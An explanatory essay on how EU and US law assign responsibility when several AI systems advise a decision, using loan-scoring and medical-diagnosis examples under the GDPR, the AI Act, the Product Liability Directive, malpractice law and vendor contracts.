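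## How the law assigns responsibility when several systems advised

A good log can show which adviser swayed a decision, but the law determines who is responsible for it. Legislators and judges have mostly developed the rules for cases with one system, so those rules may not fully cover a decision with several advisers.

Suppose a woman in the European Union applies for a loan, and the lender buys credit scores from two vendors. Vendor A puts her risk of default at 4% and vendor B puts it at 15%. The lender accepts risks of up to 8%. Its software averages the two scores, gets 9.5% and refuses the loan. If the lender refused applicants only when both scores were above 8%, she would have got the loan.

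### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked the company what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

This "I only advised" excuse had some legal basis. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If only the lender had made a decision, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

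In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

A company whose score counts as a decision may produce it only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and challenge the result. In a February 2025 ruling about a phone company that refused a customer a contract, the same court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret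 must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

### When no single score was decisive

The SCHUFA case concerned one score. The judgment does not settle how the "draws strongly" test applies when a lender uses two, so any answer is a matter of analysis.

In the example, no human takes part in the refusal, so the lender itself has made an automated decision and Article 22 applies to it directly. The woman can demand a review, but the lender can explain only the average. She needs vendor B to explain why it put her risk at 15%.

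Without vendor B's score, her estimated risk would have been 4%, well within the limit. Vendor B could reply that its score didn't decide anything alone, but that would be unconvincing. It is true only in the sense that she would also have got the loan if vendor A had put her risk at 1%, making the average 8%. Vendor A's score helped her, so she has little reason to challenge it.

The answer is less clear if a loan officer reads both scores and decides. One could then look at how the lender has treated other applicants. The table shows invented refusal rates for two lenders.

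| Risk scores | Lender 1 refuses | Lender 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 5% | 5% |
| Only A too high | 15% | 45% |
| Only B too high | 90% | 45% |
| Both too high | 98% | 98% |

Lender 1 draws strongly on vendor B's score and hardly at all on vendor A's. Lender 2's officers refuse fewer than half of applicants with one bad score, so they seem to weigh other evidence. If that evidence decided the woman's case, Article 22 might not cover the lender or either vendor.

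At Lender 2, two bad scores together almost guarantee a refusal, but each vendor can point out that a bad score from it alone leads to a refusal less than half the time. The court wanted to stop people from losing their protection when several companies contribute to a decision, which is a reason to treat both scores as decisions. Otherwise a lender could free its vendors from Article 22 by buying a second score. But if every score a lender consults counts as a decision, a vendor whose score made almost no difference would have the same duties as one whose score determined the outcome.

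The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, fills part of this gap. It covers most ordinary consumer loans. If the lender's assessment of a borrower involved automated processing of personal data, the borrower can get an explanation from the lender, give their own view and ask for a review. These rights apply whether or not one score was decisive. The lender may still depend on its vendors for the explanation, so it needs a contract that obliges them to provide one.

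The woman can also ask each vendor for the data it holds about her, even if neither score counts as a decision. If vendor B still lists a debt she repaid years ago, she can have it corrected. The disagreement helps her find the mistake, since a record that only one vendor holds is an obvious place to look.

Getting compensation is harder. If she borrows elsewhere and pays €2,000 more in interest, the GDPR lets her claim that loss from a company whose breach of the law caused it. When several companies are involved in "the same processing" and share responsibility for the damage, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. Two rival vendors that calculated separate scores could argue that they were not involved in the same processing. If that argument succeeded, she would have to prove what each one's breach cost her.

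### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds these labels unhelpful because other companies often adapt a system before it reaches the user. In the loan example, each vendor is a provider and the lender is the deployer of both systems.

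| | Each vendor | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test and document the system, and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements | Assess how its use could affect people's fundamental rights |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
| Logging | Build in automatic logs and keep those under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
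| Information | Supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits | Tell applicants that it uses the system |

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its deadline will generally be exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

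Even after the deadline, the Act will regulate the two scores more closely than the step that combines them. Each vendor will document and test its own system, but the lender's average is a simple rule that a person wrote, so it probably doesn't meet the Act's definition of an AI system. If the lender instead trained a model to weight the scores, that model probably would be an AI system, and the lender might take on a provider's duties for it, even though the woman could lose the loan under either method.

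The Act partly covers how systems work together. Vendors must make a high-risk system resilient to errors that arise from its interaction with other systems. The lender must also describe the process in which it will use each score in its fundamental rights assessment, and a sensible lender would explain there what happens when the scores disagree.

Human oversight is a weaker safeguard here because a loan officer who can override either score still has little basis for choosing between 4% and 15%. Reed and colleagues note that when AI only analyses and presents information, the regulated business remains responsible for the decision. They also warn that staff may start to approve whatever the system suggests, which the business has to counter with training and procedures.

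The lender may also be unaware of the risks it is supposed to manage. Reed and colleagues give three reasons. A vendor may keep a known weakness secret for commercial reasons, the vendor may not know about the weakness either, or the problem may appear only when two companies' technologies interact. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but give suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the loan example, the lender would answer for the averaging rule and vendor B for the old debt in its records.

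Logs may not settle the matter either. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, settings or thresholds that produced a particular result. The lender could therefore have a record of the 15% but be unable to reproduce it after vendor B's next update.

### When two vendors share a loss

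The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses, so an injured patient can use it and the refused borrower can't.

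Suppose a patient has harmless scar tissue on her lung. Vendor A's scan reader labels it cancer after a faulty update, and vendor B's risk model underestimates her risk of bleeding because it misreads her weight. If either system had worked properly, the surgeon would have ordered a biopsy first. Instead she operates, and the patient suffers a severe bleed that costs her €300,000. Her claim could run as follows:

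1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a laboratory report that the tissue was a scar. The court can then order both vendors to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. Vendor A refuses to hand over its test records, so the court presumes that its product was defective.
3. Vendor B cooperates, but its model is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult. If the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes one. Each vendor can try to rebut the presumption against it.
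4. The court finds both vendors liable for the same harm. Their liability is joint and several, which means that the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either one.
5. She collects it from vendor A, which then claims a contribution from vendor B under national law. If the court puts vendor B's share at 40%, vendor A gets €120,000 back.

Joint liability matters most when one vendor can't pay.

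| Situation | Patient receives | Vendor A pays in the end | Vendor B pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, both vendors can pay | €300,000 | €180,000 | €120,000 |
| Joint liability, vendor B is bankrupt | €300,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Each vendor owes only its share, vendor B is bankrupt | €180,000 | €180,000 | €0 |

Suppose vendor B had sold the hospital a second scan reader, which correctly labelled the shadow a scar. Vendor B would owe nothing. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a vendor owes the patient, so vendor A would have to pay her in full even if it showed that the surgeon should have noticed the conflict and ordered a biopsy. Vendor A could then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

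The patient still has to establish, by proof or through a presumption, that vendor A's product was defective, and a wrong answer alone does not establish that. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A system that reads scans may provide that level of safety even if it is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and another system with the same overall accuracy will be right about some of those 10. Disagreement between the two systems is therefore weak evidence of a defect, and a faulty update would be much stronger evidence.

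Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product. This could help when each adviser works well alone but their combined advice is dangerous. If a vendor knows that hospitals connect its risk model to a drug checker, a court might expect the two to work together safely. The Directive leaves much of the law on causation to national courts, including how to treat a 5 to 0 vote in which no single adviser's vote decided the result.

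Vendors may argue that they sell information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not strictly liable for a health column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The argument seems weaker for an AI adviser, because the software that produces the advice is itself a product.

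### Following or rejecting advice in American medicine

Product liability covers the vendors, but a patient can also sue the doctor. American courts usually judge the doctor by the standard of care, which is what competent doctors customarily do. *Digital health technology-specific risks for medical malpractice liability* (Rowland, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen that applies this standard to AI advice. It compares the framework with the results of an experiment in which 2,000 American adults acted as jurors in simulated cases. The table covers the four combinations in which a patient is harmed.

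| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Framework's prediction | Mock jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Rejects it | Liable | Liable |
| Standard care, but wrong | Follows it | Not liable | Accepting standard advice may reduce the risk of liability |
| Unusual care, and right | Rejects it | Not liable | Mixed |
| Unusual care, but wrong | Follows it | Liable | Possibly not liable |

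The framework in effect favors standard care. If one AI recommends the usual operation and another recommends an unusual drug, a doctor who wants to avoid a lawsuit should operate, even if the second AI is often right. The jurors' answers weaken that incentive somewhat, because the jurors were more willing to excuse a doctor who followed unusual advice and less willing to excuse one who rejected it.

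Neither the framework nor the experiment covers two AIs that recommend different but equally accepted treatments. Some American courts protect a doctor who chooses between two respected schools of thought, and the same reasoning could apply to a doctor who chooses between two such recommendations. It would not help when the AIs disagree about a scan, because whether a shadow is cancer is a question of fact.

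Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of conflict in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows roughly how many sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
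| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but often raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

An AI that disagreed with the radiologist hurt the defence much more than an AI that agreed helped it. Telling people about the false alarms removed all of the effect in the brain bleed case but only part of it in the cancer case. A hospital that records how often each reader raises false alarms could therefore show those figures in court as well as on the surgeon's screen.

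The experiment used one AI, and adding more would probably make the doctor's legal position worse. If an AI scan reader catches 70% of cancers, a patient whose doctor missed one can point to an AI warning 70% of the time. With five independent readers, at least one will have caught the cancer 99.8% of the time. But if each reader also raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, 41% of healthy patients will get at least one false alarm. A doctor worried about lawsuits might order a biopsy for all of them, and some would suffer complications from a test they did not need.

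Avoiding AI doesn't remove the risk. Rowland and colleagues cite a review of 477 closed malpractice cases, which found that decision-support tools might have prevented more than $40 million in claims.

### Liability sinks

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability for AI recommendations they can't properly check, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it concerns who pays compensation as well as who gets the blame.

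One argument, based mainly on English law, is that the doctor is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company must hire expensive experts to identify a defect in a complex product. The older product liability law in England and Wales may not cover software supplied without hardware, and it applies to a product as it was when supplied, so later updates don't count. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. The employer usually pays, because it is liable for its staff's negligence, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault.

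The doctor could seek a contribution from the software company, but would have to prove that the company was liable too, and the company's contract may rule out such claims. Companies also have a regulatory reason to leave the final decision to the doctor, because a system that only supports clinicians is cheaper and quicker to bring to market than one that makes diagnoses.

Lawton and colleagues point out that a doctor who decides first and then checks the AI avoids the problem only when the AI agrees with the doctor. Such agreement will be less common with several AIs. They would prefer systems that predict the results of each treatment, so that the doctor and patient can discuss the options. The doctor's role would then be more like weighing colleagues' opinions in a meeting. These predictions would help with incompatible advice, because the patient could see what they would give up with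 each option, but they would help less when two systems predict different results for the same treatment.

Lawton runs clinical AI at a hospital trust and declares an interest as "a potential liability sink". The paper explains why patients would tend to sue clinicians but gives no figures for how often they do. Its criticisms of product law apply less in the EU now that the revised Directive covers software and the updates a manufacturer controls.

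### The American Medical Association's framework

American doctors have made the same argument. On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms a patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In it, the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that doctors can't be the ones who protect patients from AI's mistakes, because they have too little control over how companies build it and how hospitals introduce it.

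The AMA's general principle is that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. According to MedTech Dive, earlier AMA policy similarly held that developers were "in the best position" to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The new framework also gives health systems duties, which makes more sense when several products advise on one patient. If a hospital uses scan readers from two vendors, neither vendor may know about the other's product, but the hospital chose both.

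In November the AMA went further and called for new laws. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The laws would also require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible if it caused harm.

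The case for protecting the doctor is strongest when she can't see what went wrong. Bettelheim gives the AMA's example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to check. But the words "as intended" would be hard to apply when several systems advise. If two products each come with an instruction to investigate every warning, and one warns of cancer while the other warns against a biopsy, the doctor can't use both as intended. A law would have to specify what protects her then, such as following the hospital's written procedure for conflicts.

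The AMA represents the people its proposal would protect, and the other groups have interests too:

- **Hospitals** generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because customers can't easily find flaws in an opaque product. A week before the AMA's framework, Healthcare Dive's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reported a similar position from health care providers.
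- **Device makers** have resisted extra duties. Their trade group, AdvaMed, has asked the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.
- **AI laboratories** are in a "standoff" with health systems over who will control AI agents and answer for them, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Anderson as saying that in most states the health care provider is still liable.

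The hospitals and AdvaMed were mainly addressing how regulators should oversee AI devices, not replying directly to the AMA's proposal on lawsuits. Their positions still show where a bargain would be difficult. Everyone can accept that responsibility should be shared, but hospitals want vendors to monitor for failures after a sale, and device makers oppose some of the rules that would require this.

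The law shows a few signs of changing. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability, and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms and society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

In an Alabama case, the family of a patient who had died brought a lawsuit involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts followed that reasoning, a vendor could avoid much of its liability by describing its product as an adviser. A law that also protected the doctor could then leave the patient with nobody to sue, unless the law stopped vendors from relying on such terms.

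### Contracts between vendors and users

Contracts could fill some of the gaps that these laws leave. The table lists terms that a lender or hospital could ask for.

| Law | Where it focuses on a single system | Contract term that could help |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Whether the lender drew strongly on a particular score | Each vendor helps explain its score, even if another score tipped the decision |
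| AI Act | Documentation and logs for each system | Every log uses the same case number and records the model version and settings |
| Product Liability Directive | Whether a particular product was defective | Each vendor tests its product with the others the hospital uses and gives notice of updates |
| US malpractice law | Whether the doctor was right to follow or reject the AI | The hospital covers staff who follow its written procedure for conflicts |

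The wording of an indemnity can matter as much as having one. Suppose an American hospital pays a patient $1 million after two AI products gave bad advice. Each vendor has promised to cover losses "caused solely by" its product. Each can blame the other, so the hospital recovers nothing. If the contracts instead covered losses "to the extent caused by" each product, and an arbitrator put the vendors' shares at 30% each, the hospital would recover $600,000. If one vendor's contract also capped its payments at its annual fee of $100,000, the total would fall to $400,000.

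Investigators often can't determine these shares with any confidence, so the contracts could set a default, such as a third each for the hospital and the two vendors. The default would apply unless someone proved a different division. This split would be crude, but the vendors would know their exposure in advance and could insure against it. A vendor that kept good records would also have a reason to produce them, since they might reduce its share.

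In *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, the American law firm ArentFox Schiff expects vendors to resist broad indemnities, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for others. The firm also advises customers to make sure indemnities cover claims of algorithmic bias. A large hospital chain may have enough bargaining power to insist, but a small clinic often has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

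Those terms can put the risk on the clinician. KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, describes them as a list of the checks, documentation and supervision that the vendor expects. Most clinicians never read the list. With several products, they might not have time to do everything listed. If three vendors each expect a doctor to spend four minutes checking their output, she needs 12 minutes per patient before she considers why the outputs conflict. A hospital should add up these requirements before it buys another adviser, because a patient's lawyer may use any skipped checks as evidence against the doctor.

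Contracts also can't limit what a vendor owes an injured patient under the Product Liability Directive, though the vendor can arrange for another company to reimburse it. If a hospital in the EU agreed to cover vendor A's losses, the patient could still collect the full €300,000 from vendor A, but the hospital would bear the cost of a defect in software it did not write. Hospitals should therefore look for such a clause before signing.
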